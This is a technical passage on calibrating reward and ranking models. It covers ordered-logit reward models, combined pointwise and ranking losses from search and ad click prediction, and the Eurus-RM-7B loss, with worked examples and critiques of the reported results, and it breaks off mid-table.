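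Afsharrad and colleagues compared the symmetric version of the model with three fixed treatments of grades: margins, weights and preset soft labels. Across three language models, two training sets and two benchmarks, it had the highest average accuracy in seven of twelve comparisons. Its largest lead on RewardBench was 0.843 to 0.802, for Llama trained on HelpSteer2, but for Zephyr on the same data it scored 0.768, below the 0.807 for soft labels. All the runs used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Learned thresholds work well even when annotators use the scale differently. When the researchers shifted training labels by one grade, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even with every label shifted.

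On RewardBench, the ordered-logit model misordered 282 pairs compared with 433 for the plain Bradley-Terry model, a clear improvement. The average margin of its errors was also smaller, at 0.5 points compared with 3.8. Afsharrad and colleagues count the smaller margins as better calibration, but the difference could be largely a change of scale. Dividing all of the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 7.6 would reduce the average margin of its errors from 3.8 to 0.5 points without changing any rankings, and it would shrink the margins of its correct decisions by the same factor.

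They also tried fitting the thresholds after training an ordinary reward model. On 448 held-out comparisons, the jointly trained model predicted the exact grade in 29.7% of cases, compared with 10.9% to 16.1% for the three models whose thresholds were fitted afterwards. Random guessing among seven grades would be right 14.3% of the time, so two of the three did worse than chance. The cause may be a poor fit more than a lack of information in the scores. Thresholds alone cannot correct score differences that are too large for the fixed curve of the sigmoid, so a fairer comparison would also fit a temperature.

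### What a tie leaves open

Ties counteract an inflated score scale more directly than any other label, because training with Z = 0.5 pushes the two scores together whenever they differ.

Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair does not change the pairwise loss. Suppose annotators would accept each of two responses to one prompt with probability 0.05, and each of two responses to another prompt with probability 0.95. The true logits are −2.94 for both responses in the first pair and 2.94 for both in the second. Annotators label each pair a tie, and both pairs have a score difference of zero, so they contribute the same loss. Raising both scores in the first pair to 2.94 would not change that loss. The same is true of graded preferences, because the ordered-logit loss also depends on scores only through their difference, Δ. An annotator who marks two responses as equal gives evidence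 about how far apart they are, but would have to add "both good" or "both bad" to give evidence about the acceptance probability.

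## Search and advertising, where order and probability were first trained together

When a search engine shows ten results and the user clicks two, each result is labeled as clicked or not, and each clicked result also counts as preferred to each unclicked one on the same page. Engineers who rank search results and ads therefore had labels for both pointwise and pairwise losses, and they were combining the two losses more than a decade before reward models became common. In their setting, a query takes the place of the prompt, and documents, ads or videos take the place of completions.

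### Bids multiplied by click probabilities

An advertiser who pays per click submits a bid, and the platform's expected revenue from showing the ad is the bid times the probability of a click. If one ad has a bid of $1.00 and a click probability of 0.02, and another has a bid of $0.40 and a probability of 0.06, the expected revenues are 2.0 and 2.4 cents, so the second ad should win. Adding 3 to the logits of both probabilities changes them to 0.29 and 0.56. They are still in the right order, but the expected revenues become 29 and 22 cents, so the first ad wins. Doubling both original probabilities would not change the winner, but it would overstate the expected revenue from these ads when the platform compares them with an ad whose advertiser pays a fixed price per view.

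Ranking losses train a model to order items, but not to predict the probability of a click. RankNet applies the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair of one clicked and one unclicked item from the same list. ListNet's cross-entropy loss uses a softmax to turn the scores of a whole list into shares, then compares those shares with the clicks. In *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation*, Qin, Yan and colleagues (2021) call such losses translation-invariant, because adding the same constant to every score in a list doesn't change the loss. A ranker can therefore order two documents correctly with scores of 10000.001 and 10000.0. Engineers accept this because ranking losses usually order a page better than pointwise losses do.

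eBay kept two separate models. Hallman, in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, describes the scores of a pairwise model as "individually meaningless" and uses only the rank that the model gives each ad. A small logistic regression takes this rank and the score of a pointwise model as its inputs. Converting scores to ranks removes any offset they share, and the pointwise model supplies the level. In live use the combination raised the click-through rate without reducing ad revenue.

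### One model or two steps

Sculley proposed training a single model on both losses in 2010, under the name combined regression and ranking. The general form is a weighted sum,

L = (1 − α) · L_point + α · L_rank,

where α lies between 0 and 1. On tasks that included predicting ad clicks, Sculley found that the sum often did as well as the better of the two losses alone, on ranking metrics and regression metrics alike. For rare events it sometimes improved the regression metrics too, since comparisons add information where positive labels are scarce.

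Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, first trained a model with a ranking loss and then fitted a curve from its scores to probabilities. The simplest such curve is Platt scaling, σ(a·r + b), which adds a constant b to the single factor of temperature scaling. Developers choose a and b to minimise log loss on labelled single items. Menon and colleagues instead used isotonic regression, which assumes only that the curve never falls. It sorts the items by score and finds the non-decreasing values with the smallest squared distance from the labels. If five items in ascending order of score have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. One weakness is that any new item scoring above the fourth gets a probability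 of 1, based on only two observations.

Menon and colleagues prove that the two steps can recover the true probabilities. Let η(x) be the true probability that example x is positive. The best ranker orders examples by η, so its score is c(η(x)) for some strictly increasing function c. Suppose the score is also calibrated, so that among examples with score s, a share s are positive. The examples with score s are those with η(x) = c⁻¹(s), so the share of positives among them is also c⁻¹(s). Therefore c⁻¹(s) = s, and the score equals η(x). The proof requires both calibration and the correct order across all examples.

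In Menon and colleagues' experiments, isotonic regression mattered more than the ranking loss. On GCAT, a collection of news texts, their method had a mean squared error of 0.0419, compared with 0.0557 for Sculley's and 0.0579 for plain logistic regression. Adding isotonic regression to logistic regression reduced its error to 0.0423. They did not apply isotonic regression to Sculley's model, so the comparison with it favours their own method. On hospital records, the three methods performed almost equally well. On a charity mailing, where the measure was profit, theirs earned $13,671, compared with $13,250 for Sculley's and $13,338 for logistic regression. Isotonic regression did not always help, and on the same mailing it lowered the profit of logistic regression by $476.

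### Offsets that no single curve can undo

Menon and colleagues compared every positive example in the data set with every negative one, so their ranking loss penalised any positive ranked below a negative. A reward model trained on pairs of completions of the same prompt is not penalised for misordering completions of different prompts, so the proof's condition can fail badly.

In the earlier example of four completions, the shifted scores were 5.0 and 3.3 for the two bad completions of prompt A, and −1.0 and −2.7 for the two good completions of prompt B. Any increasing curve keeps both bad completions above both good ones. In ascending order of score, the true acceptance rates are 0.90, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.10. With unlimited labels, isotonic regression averages all four, because that is the non-decreasing fit with the least squared error. Every completion therefore gets a probability of 0.50.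 The ECE is then zero, but the log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.21 for the true probabilities. Platt scaling does no better as long as its slope a is positive. If a is allowed to be negative, the fitted value will be negative, because that puts prompt B above prompt A, but it also reverses the order within both prompts.

Platt's constant b corrects an offset shared by all prompts. Offsets that differ by prompt require either a prompt-dependent correction or a training loss that sets the level of each prompt's scores.

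### How a pointwise term fixes the level

Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, brought the combined loss to deep networks. Part of their motive was that the scores of a model trained only on a ranking loss can drift without limit when training never stops. For a list of items with scores r_i and labels y_i (1 for clicked, 0 for unclicked), their loss is

L = (1 − α) · Σ −[y_i log σ(r_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(r_i))] + α · (−1/C) · Σ y_i log(exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j)),

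where C is the number of clicked items. The first part is sigmoid cross-entropy, the log loss of each item's predicted click probability. The second is softmax cross-entropy.

Adding a constant w to every score in the list changes the first part of the loss but not the second, the ranking part, whose gradients over the list therefore sum to zero. Apart from the factor 1 − α, the derivative of the expected first part with respect to w is Σ(σ(r_i + w) − P_i), where P_i is the true click probability of item i. This is zero only when the predicted probabilities add up to the expected number of clicks. So if the network is flexible enough, minimizing the combined loss gives the correct expected number of clicks for each query, whatever the value of α. Any conflict between the two parts affects only how that total is divided among the items.

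### Two minima

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* that pointwise sigmoid cross-entropy and softmax cross-entropy conflict when combined, because different scores minimize them. Sigmoid cross-entropy is lowest when an item's score is r_i = log(P_i / (1 − P_i)), where P_i is its click probability. Softmax cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax shares are proportional to the click probabilities, which means r_i = log P_i plus any constant that is the same for every item. The difference between two items' scores is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their odds under the sigmoid loss, but the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under the softmax loss.

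If two items have click probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40, their odds are 4 and 0.67, a ratio of 6, so the pointwise part of the loss is lowest when their scores differ by 1.79. The probabilities have a ratio of 2, so the softmax part is lowest when the scores differ by 0.69. With α = 0.5 and the factor 1/C left out for now, the combined loss is lowest at predicted probabilities of 0.72 and 0.48. These have the correct order and the correct sum, 1.2, but they are too close together.

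The conflict almost vanishes when clicks are rare, because small probabilities are nearly equal to their odds. For probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the two target differences are 0.70 and 0.69. This helps explain why the combined loss could work well for advertising, but it would distort probabilities more where most items are good.

Pairwise losses need not conflict with the pointwise part. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that they do, but the proof sets σ(r₁ − r₂) equal to the probability that the first item gets a click and the second does not. This overlooks pairs with equal labels, which add nothing to a pairwise loss. If the items have click probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40 and clicks are independent, the first item alone gets a click with probability 0.80 · 0.60 = 0.48, and the second alone with probability 0.40 · 0.20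 = 0.08. The pairwise loss is then lowest at σ(r₁ − r₂) = 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.857, which gives a score difference of 1.79, the same as sigmoid cross-entropy gives. This result depends on independence. If users click exactly one item per page, the probability that only the first item gets a click is its click probability, and the pairwise loss has the same target as the softmax.

### Making the minima coincide

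Bai and colleagues keep the pointwise part and change the ranking part. In the softmax, they replace exp(r_i) with σ(r_i):

L_list = −(1/C) · Σ y_i log(σ(r_i) / Σ_j σ(r_j)).

This loss compares each item's share of the total predicted probability with its share of clicks. It is lowest when σ(r_i) / Σσ(r_j) equals P_i / ΣP_j for every item. This condition holds if σ(r_i) = P_i for every item, as the pointwise part requires. In the two-item example, predictions of 0.80 and 0.40 minimize the sigmoid cross-entropy and also give shares of two thirds and one third, which match the shares of clicks. The new ranking part cannot replace the pointwise one because it depends only on the ratios between predictions, so predictions of 0.40 and 0.20 would minimize it equally well.

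The factor 1/C makes the agreement slightly inexact. The proof by Bai and colleagues replaces each label with its average before dividing by C, but C varies from one page view to the next. When a user clicks both items, each click counts for half. With independent clicks, the first item's expected weight is 0.48 + 0.32/2 = 0.64 and the second item's is 0.08 + 0.32/2 = 0.24, a ratio of 2.67 instead of the true 2. The table gives the predictions that minimise each combined loss at α = 0.5.

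| Ranking part | Without the factor 1/C | With the factor 1/C |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.72 and 0.48 | 0.75 and 0.45 |
| Shares of sigmoids | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.81 and 0.38 |

The repaired loss gives values much closer to the true 0.80 and 0.40, and they would match exactly if the factor were left out.

### Tests on search data and on YouTube

Bai and colleagues compared the losses on three public collections of search queries, each with about 30,000 queries and with documents described by numerical features. They reduced the graded relevance labels to relevant or irrelevant, which left 48.6% of documents relevant in Web30K, 78.1% in Yahoo and 3.7% in Istella. They used the same network with three hidden layers throughout. They measured ranking by NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results.

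| Training loss | Web30K: NDCG@10 / log loss | Yahoo: NDCG@10 / log loss | Istella: NDCG@10 / log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 0.463 / 0.600 | 0.685 / 0.430 | 0.656 / 0.061 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.458 / 23.8 | 0.699 / 16.0 | 0.684 / 60.6 |
| Softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.458 / 0.610 | 0.699 / 0.504 | 0.684 / 0.063 |
| Sigmoid plus softmax | 0.467 / 0.624 | 0.701 / 0.463 | 0.686 / 0.064 |
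| Sigmoid plus shares of sigmoids | 0.468 / 0.603 | 0.705 / 0.419 | 0.690 / 0.063 |

The log losses in the second row show how far a free offset can drift in a trained network. An irrelevant document with a large score r adds about r to the log loss, so a log loss of 60.6 on Istella implies typical scores of around 60. After a sigmoid, almost every document has a predicted probability of relevance near 1, although 96% are irrelevant.

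Platt scaling removes most of this error, but how well it works depends on the data. On Istella it brings the log loss to within 0.002 of the best result. On Yahoo it leaves a log loss of 0.504, compared with about 0.53 for predicting the overall relevance rate of 78.1% for every document. The scores order Yahoo's documents well within a query, but converting them all with a single curve gives probabilities little better than that constant prediction, as one would expect if the offsets differ from query to query.

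With a pointwise loss added, both combined losses gave slightly better rankings than the softmax alone on all three collections. Changing from softmax to shares of sigmoids reduced the log loss by 0.044 on Yahoo, 0.021 on Web30K and 0.001 on Istella. The reduction was larger where more of the documents were relevant, as the analysis of the two minima predicts, though this pattern rests on only three collections. Bai and colleagues state that their method consistently beats Platt scaling on regression metrics, but its log loss on Istella was slightly higher, at 0.0634 against 0.0628. They chose the combined models by NDCG@10 and the pointwise model by log loss, so other values of α might have given the combined models better probabilities.

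YouTube's search system already used a pointwise model, and other parts of the system relied on its click predictions. With a weight of only 0.001 on the ranking part, sigmoid plus softmax improved NDCG@10 by 0.15% but worsened log loss by 0.13%. It also lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model separates clicks from non-clicks, by 0.37%. The repaired loss improved NDCG@10 by 0.13%, worsened log loss by only 0.03% and raised the area under the curve by 0.22%. In a live test it increased clicks from search by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

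### Kuaishou's comparison

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger comparison at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They trained each model on 1.88 billion records from five days of video searches and tested it on the sixth. Besides ECE, they report the ratio of predicted to actual clicks, which should be 1.

| Training loss | NDCG@10 | Log loss | Predicted / actual clicks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
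| Pointwise | 0.7269 | 0.5612 | 1.02 | 0.0047 |
| RankNet | 0.7297 | 2.7337 | 7.83 | 0.5438 |
| Softmax | 0.7303 | 2.9845 | 8.13 | 0.5975 |
| Pointwise plus RankNet | 0.7279 | 0.5623 | 0.98 | 0.0057 |
| Pointwise plus softmax | 0.7282 | 0.5621 | 1.03 | 0.0065 |
| Pointwise plus shares of sigmoids | 0.7298 | 0.5615 | 0.99 | 0.0044 |
| Self-boosted | 0.7315 | 0.5610 | 1.01 | 0.0045 |

The log losses are inconsistent with the other columns. Predicted probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a ratio of 8.13 means that users clicked at most 12.3% of the items. Predicting the average click rate for every item would then give a log loss of 0.37 or less, below the 0.56 of the best models. The log losses must be on some other scale, so they can only be compared with each other.

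Here, unlike on the public collections, both older combined losses ranked worse than their ranking part alone and predicted clicks slightly worse than the pointwise loss alone. This included the combination with RankNet, whose minimum should agree with that of the pointwise loss if clicks are independent. But clicks on the same page may well not be independent, and a network trained on each record only once may not reach any minimum.

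Another variant from Yan and colleagues adds an artificial item to every list as an anchor, much as Rho and Lee's reward model treats rejection as another option. It had an NDCG@10 of 0.7302 in Kuaishou's test, but its ECE of 0.0126 was about twice that of the other combined losses. If the anchor has a score of 0 and a label of y₀, the loss is lowest when exp(r_i) = P_i / y₀, so a sigmoid may be the wrong function for converting the scores to probabilities.

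The self-boosted method of Zhang and colleagues addresses a practical problem as well as the conflict. A ranking loss needs all the items of one list in the same training batch, so engineers can't shuffle individual records, which would help to prevent overfitting. Kuaishou's servers therefore store the scores that the deployed model gave to the other items on the page. The ranking loss compares the new model's score for one item with these stored scores, so the records can be shuffled individually. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the method's gain to shuffling. In a live test, the whole system raised the click-through rate by 4.81% over the pointwise model, compared with 1.01% for the loss function of Bai and colleagues.

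### Curves that depend on the query

The other component of the self-boosted method is a calibrator with a different curve for each query. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 intervals, and the curve rises across each one. A small network computes the 100 rises from features of the user and the request, but not of the item, so all items in a query share the same curve and keep their order. The calibrator learns from a pointwise loss, and its gradients don't reach the ranking model.

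A calibrator of this kind could correct the scores of the four completions, lowering those for prompt A and raising those for prompt B, if features of the prompts predict the offsets and labels for single completions are available to learn from. On Kuaishou's data, it did only slightly better than Platt scaling. Platt scaling reduced the softmax model's ECE from 0.5975 to 0.0073, and the calibrator reduced it to 0.0065.

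Pooled ECE is a poor test of such a correction because errors in different groups can cancel. If a model predicts a click probability of 0.05 on two websites with equal traffic, and the true rates are 0.02 and 0.08, the ECE is zero. In *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also measured the relative error within groups, such as all the ads on one site. They trained a click model on the advertising data set Avazu, fitted each calibrator on 8.1 million later records and tested it on the next 8.1 million.

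| Calibrator | ECE | Relative error by site | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0413 | 0.421 | 0.7413 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0109 | 0.229 | 0.7413 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0088 | 0.231 | 0.7413 |
| Kuaishou's calibrator | 0.0051 | 0.142 | 0.7516 |
| New calibrator | 0.0033 | 0.117 | 0.7521 |

AUC is the probability that a clicked item scores higher than an unclicked one when both are drawn at random from the whole dataset. Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot change it because they preserve the overall order. The last two calibrators raised it, so they corrected errors in the order of the scores as well as in their level.

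The new calibrator can learn any smooth increasing curve. It models the curve's slope with a network that has only positive outputs, then integrates the slope to get the curve. Other networks compute a scale and an offset from the features of each record. When the researchers removed the features from the curve-building network, the relative error by site rose from 0.117 to 0.212 and the AUC fell back to 0.7413. Thus, when every record had to share one curve, even a very flexible curve was hardly better than Platt's two parameters. Because the features here include those of the item, this calibrator, unlike Kuaishou's original design, can also change the order within a query.

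Such calibrators need far more labels than most collections of text contain. In *Explain then Rank*, Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to apply Yan and colleagues' anchored loss to language models that rank passages. Their two collections had 97 and 48 training queries, compared with tens of thousands in the public search data, and the models were so large that only a small fraction of each list's irrelevant documents fit in memory. They instead had a language model explain why each document was or was not relevant, and the ranker scored those explanations. Preference data for reward models falls between these extremes, often covering thousands of prompts. Its lists are short enough to fit in any batch, but it usually lacks pointwise labels.

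## The Eurus reward model, which pushes chosen scores up and rejected scores down

In mathematics and programming, developers can often get pointwise labels easily by comparing a completion with a reference answer or running it on test cases. If every pair contains one correct and one incorrect completion, the comparison label also provides a pointwise label for each completion. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) used such pairs to add a pointwise loss to the training of Eurus-RM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that they first released in 2024.

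The pairs come from UltraInteract, a collection of about 86,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic from twelve existing data sets. Language models attempted each problem, and Yuan and colleagues checked the attempts against known solutions. After an incorrect attempt, the model received its error and a critique by GPT-4 and tried again, for up to five turns. Pairing correct with incorrect attempts gave about 220,000 pairs.

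### The observation behind the added loss

The idea came from training language models, not reward models. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the score λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model before DPO and λ is the KL weight. The score is positive if DPO has made the completion more probable.

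Yuan and colleagues compared DPO with two alternatives, KTO and NCA. Under DPO, the scores of both correct and incorrect answers fell, and correct answers ended at −1.26. The scores of correct answers rose to 0.40 under KTO and 0.16 under NCA. KTO also had the highest average on twelve tests, at 48.8, followed by NCA at 48.1 and DPO at 44.5. The average before preference training was 46.5. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the level of the scores matters in reasoning because a problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones, so lowering an incorrect answer's probability does little to make a correct one more likely.

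The pattern is based on only three methods, and it weakened with more data. With a Llama-3 model and a larger training mixture that included newly generated solutions, DPO averaged 51.0, slightly above NCA at 50.8 and below KTO at 52.2.

The analogy with reward models is also loose. The probabilities of all completions must add up to 1, so DPO cannot raise the score of every completion of a prompt. A DPO score of zero means the completion is exactly as probable as it was before training. A reward model's scores have no such constraint or fixed zero point, so a negative score for a correct answer is an error only if a developer has given zero a meaning.

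### The loss and its gradients

Eurus-RM-7B gives zero a meaning through two added terms:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) − log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_r),

where r_c is the score of the correct completion and r_r that of the incorrect one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The others are ordinary log loss, with a label of 1 for the correct completion and 0 for the incorrect one. This is a combined loss of the kind used in search, with equal weights on all three terms.

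With Δ = r_c − r_r, the gradients are

∂L/∂r_c = −(1 − σ(Δ)) − (1 − σ(r_c)),

∂L/∂r_r = (1 − σ(Δ)) + σ(r_r).

Suppose the correct completion scores 5 and the incorrect one scores 3. The Bradley-Terry term pushes the correct score up and the incorrect score down, each with a gradient of size 0.12. The added terms contribute only another 0.007 to the upward push on the correct score, but they add 0.95 to the downward push on the incorrect score, because a score of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability of being correct.

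The Bradley-Terry gradients with respect to r_c and r_r cancel when summed, so the gradients of the full loss sum to σ(r_c) + σ(r_r) − 1. This is zero only when r_c = −r_r, so the extra loss terms pull the mean score of each pair towards zero.

Yuan and colleagues applied the full loss only to UltraInteract. They obtained another 240,000 UltraInteract pairs by matching correct attempts with incorrect ones from other turns, according to the preprint of the same title (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024). They used the Bradley-Terry loss alone for 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 3,000 from UltraSafety, a data set about harmful requests. About 57% of the pairs therefore had pointwise labels. The level of the scores for ordinary conversation depends on what the shared network transfers from mathematics and code.

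The training curves show that with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, rejected completions had positive scores for most of training, so their sigmoids would have been above 0.5. With the added terms, chosen scores became positive and rejected scores negative, as intended.

The scale can still grow without limit on separable data, because the added terms also approach zero as correct scores rise and incorrect scores fall. The download page for OpenBMB's *Eurus-RM-7B* gives an example pair of answers about the word "sural" whose scores differ by 47.4. Interpreted as a preference probability, this difference means a judge would have about a 2 in 10²¹ chance of preferring the rejected answer. At least one of the two scores must also be 23.7 or more from zero, so its sigmoid is practically 0 or 1. Such confidence is hardly justified, since the rejected answer's fault is that it describes the sural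 nerve when the question asks about a part of the body.

### What the ablations measured

Yuan and colleagues trained one version of the reward model without the added terms and another without the Bradley-Terry term. They tested how often each version preferred the better of two completions on RewardBench, excluding one group of older data sets.

| Version | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
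|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 82.4 |
| Without the added terms | 96.4 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| Without the Bradley-Terry term | 96.8 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 80.8 |

The added terms raised accuracy by 9.5 points on reasoning and by 5.4 points on Chat-Hard, where the two completions are harder to tell apart. The pointwise labels therefore did not reduce ranking accuracy on this benchmark. But when all scores are zero, each term contributes 0.69 to the loss, so adding two terms triples the loss of every UltraInteract pair relative to pairs from the other data sets. Some of the gain on reasoning may come from giving reasoning data more weight. Training with three times the Bradley-Terry loss on UltraInteract would test this.

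The three versions differ little on the other tests. On AutoJ, which measures agreement with human judgments, the full loss and the version without the added terms both scored 80.7, and the version without the Bradley-Terry term scored 81.9. On MT-Bench, which also measures this, all three scored between 79.3 and 79.6. The preprint's AutoJ scores are about 16 points lower for all three, but the gaps between them are just as small.

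The preprint also tested the three versions at choosing the best of 16 answers by Mistral-7B, a small language model.

| Version | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 47.0 | 43.9 | 57.3 | 17.3 |
| Without the added terms | 50.0 | 42.1 | 56.3 | 16.9 |
| Without the Bradley-Terry term | 48.2 | 40.1 | 57.8 | 17.1 |

The averages are 41.4, 41.3 and 40.8, so the large gain on RewardBench's reasoning category did not carry over to choosing among one model's answers. None of these tests measures calibration, because they all depend only on the order of scores within a prompt.

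### Why the terms can agree on correct and incorrect pairs

For pairs of one correct and one incorrect completion, the pairwise and pointwise terms can have the same minimum. Suppose that for a given prompt, the data set draws the correct completion from a distribution q₁ and the incorrect one, independently, from a distribution q₀. A completion y then appears as the correct one with probability q₁(y) and as the incorrect one with probability q₀(y). Among its appearances, the share in which it is correct is

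p(y) = q₁(y) / (q₁(y) + q₀(y)).

The pointwise terms are lowest when σ(r(y)) = p(y). The best score is therefore the logit of p(y), which equals log(q₁(y) / q₀(y)).

Now take two completions without knowing which is correct. Either y₁ came from q₁ and y₂ from q₀, or the reverse. The probability that y₁ is the correct one is

q₁(y₁)q₀(y₂) / (q₁(y₁)q₀(y₂) + q₀(y₁)q₁(y₂)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by q₀(y₁)q₀(y₂) gives σ(logit p(y₁) − logit p(y₂)), which is the Bradley-Terry probability for these scores.

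The same scores therefore minimise every term, whatever the weights, although a real network may not reach this minimum. Unlike the combination of sigmoid and softmax cross-entropy in search, the loss doesn't force a compromise between ranking and calibration.

### Half of the training completions are correct

The probability p(y) describes completions in the training pairs, half of which are correct by construction. A language model answering the same prompt may succeed much more or less often. If its success rate is s, and its correct and incorrect answers have the same distributions q₁ and q₀, the true logit of correctness is

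log(q₁(y) / q₀(y)) + log(s / (1 − s)).

The reward model learns only the first part. If the sigmoid of its score is 0.80, the answer is correct with probability 0.31 when the language model's solve rate s on that problem is 10%, and with probability 0.97 when s is 90%. The sigmoid equals the probability that the answer is correct only when s is 50%.

These differences are realistic. In the preprint's tests, randomly chosen answers by Mistral-7B were correct for about 10% of MATH problems and 43% of GSM8K problems, and accuracy varies more across individual problems than between these averages. The problems in UltraInteract also tend to be hard. Yuan and colleagues sampled 20 attempts at a time, switched to stronger models when none was correct, and gave the model the reference solution if that failed too. A problem that a language model almost never solves still contributes one correct completion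 for each incorrect one.

This leaves an offset of −log(s / (1 − s)) in the scores that varies by prompt, so a single correction for the whole data set, like the one that would fix Rho and Lee's rebalancing example, cannot remove it. The pointwise terms also train the network to ignore difficulty. Every prompt has equally many correct and incorrect completions, so a feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic, does not help predict the label. If the network uses such a feature to lower both scores of a hard problem, the loss pushes them back towards a mean of zero. This could remove the useful information that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found in the offsets of public reward models.

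Developers could correct the offset with an estimate of s for each prompt. If 2 of 20 checked answers are correct, the estimate is 0.10 and the correction is −2.20. However, checking answers requires the reference solutions or tests that the reward model is supposed to replace, so new prompts would need a separate model to predict the success rate. Alternatively, developers could train the pointwise terms on all sampled attempts instead of balanced pairs, and keep the Bradley-Terry term for the pairs.

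The derivation also assumes that the wrong answers in training resemble those that the reward model will score in use. In UltraInteract, most correct attempts come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models, while the incorrect ones come from four open models, including Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by recognising each model's style. Yuan and colleagues removed attempts with syntax errors to prevent superficial shortcuts, but this doesn't remove differences in phrasing or layout. Using those differences would lower both the pairwise and pointwise terms in training, but it would mislead the reward model when all the answers come from one language model.

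### When chosen means only better

Most preference data does not divide into correct and incorrect completions. If both completions in a pair are bad, the added pointwise terms wrongly label the winner as good, and if both are good, they wrongly label the loser as bad.

In the earlier example of four completions, prompt A has two bad completions and prompt B has two good ones. With independent verdicts, a prompt's two completions get the same verdict 88% of the time. But annotators prefer the better completion with probability 0.845 for both prompts, so the comparison labels for A and B look the same.

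Let r₁ be the score of the better completion of either prompt and r₂ the score of the worse one. The full Eurus loss is lowest when both of its expected gradients are zero:

[σ(r₁ − r₂) − 0.845] + [σ(r₁) − 0.845] = 0,

−[σ(r₁ − r₂) − 0.845] + [σ(r₂) − 0.155] = 0.

Adding the equations gives σ(r₁) + σ(r₂) = 1, so r₂ = −r₁. Substituting this into the first equation gives σ(2r₁) + σ(r₁) = 1.69, and therefore r₁ = 1.21.

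| Completion | Acceptance probability | Score | Sigmoid of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| A, worse | 0.02 | −1.21 | 0.23 |
| B, better | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| B, worse | 0.90 | −1.21 | 0.23 |

The scores no longer rank the bad completions above the good ones, as they did with the arbitrary offsets, but they contain no information about which prompt has the good completions. The sigmoids have an average log loss of 0.82 against the annotators' verdicts, down from 2.89 with those offsets. Predicting 0.50 for every completion would give 0.69, and the true probabilities would give 0.21.

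The added terms also make the preference probability wrong, though the Bradley-Terry loss alone would get it right. They raise the score difference from 1.695 to 2.43, and the preference probability from 0.845 to 0.92. The pointwise terms alone would set the two sigmoids to 0.845 and 0.155, for a difference of 3.39 and a preference probability of 0.97, so the full loss gives a result between the two. On data of this kind, the added terms make the preference probabilities overconfident without turning the sigmoids into acceptance probabilities.

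Restricting the added terms to UltraInteract avoids most of this damage. Yuan and colleagues gave a related reason, which is that preferences in general conversation are relative and a prompt can have many valid answers.

### Training a classifier on comparison labels

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) drop the Bradley-Terry term, train an ordinary classifier to predict whether each completion was chosen or rejected, and use its logit as the reward. Their training loss is the pointwise half of the Eurus loss, but they apply it to general preferences and don't claim that it gives the probability that a completion is good. They think the Bradley-Terry loss aims at calibrated probabilities, which may be harder than getting the order right.

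The classifier's sigmoid estimates the probability that a completion beats a randomly drawn opponent. If the Bradley-Terry model describes annotators correctly, this probability is the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over opponents y′. Each term increases with r(y), so the classifier ranks completions for the same prompt in order of r(y), as long as they all face opponents from the same pool. Sun and colleagues prove a related inequality, that the logit of the win probability is at least r(y) minus a constant.

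They also prove a more general bound on how often a model that predicts annotators' choices agrees with the true order. If the model agrees with the annotators on at least a share 1 − δε of comparisons, with ε below 0.15, it agrees with the true order on at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ, where κ is the share of pairs on which annotators are not accurate enough. The bound is weak when labels are noisy. If annotators are wrong 5% of the time, no model can agree with them on more than 95% of comparisons, so δε is at least 0.05. The best possible guarantee is then 11% agreement with the true order, compared with 50% for random guessing.

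The experiments give stronger support. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators with existing reward models, varied their error rate from about 5% to 38%, and trained small networks on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text. They measured how much each network improved the selection of one answer out of 500. The Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better with noisier labels. They attribute the classifier's advantage to the win probability being an average over opponents, which varies less than the probability of winning a particular comparison. The experiments did not test calibration, and they used only simulated annotators and small networks.

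The choice of which completions to compare determines what the classifier's scores mean across prompts. In the four-completion example, comparing completions within each prompt gives win probabilities of 0.845 and 0.155 for both prompts. The probabilities are different if each completion is instead compared with the other three equally often.

| Completion | Acceptance probability | Win probability within its prompt | Win probability against all three |
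|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 0.10 | 0.845 | 0.29 |
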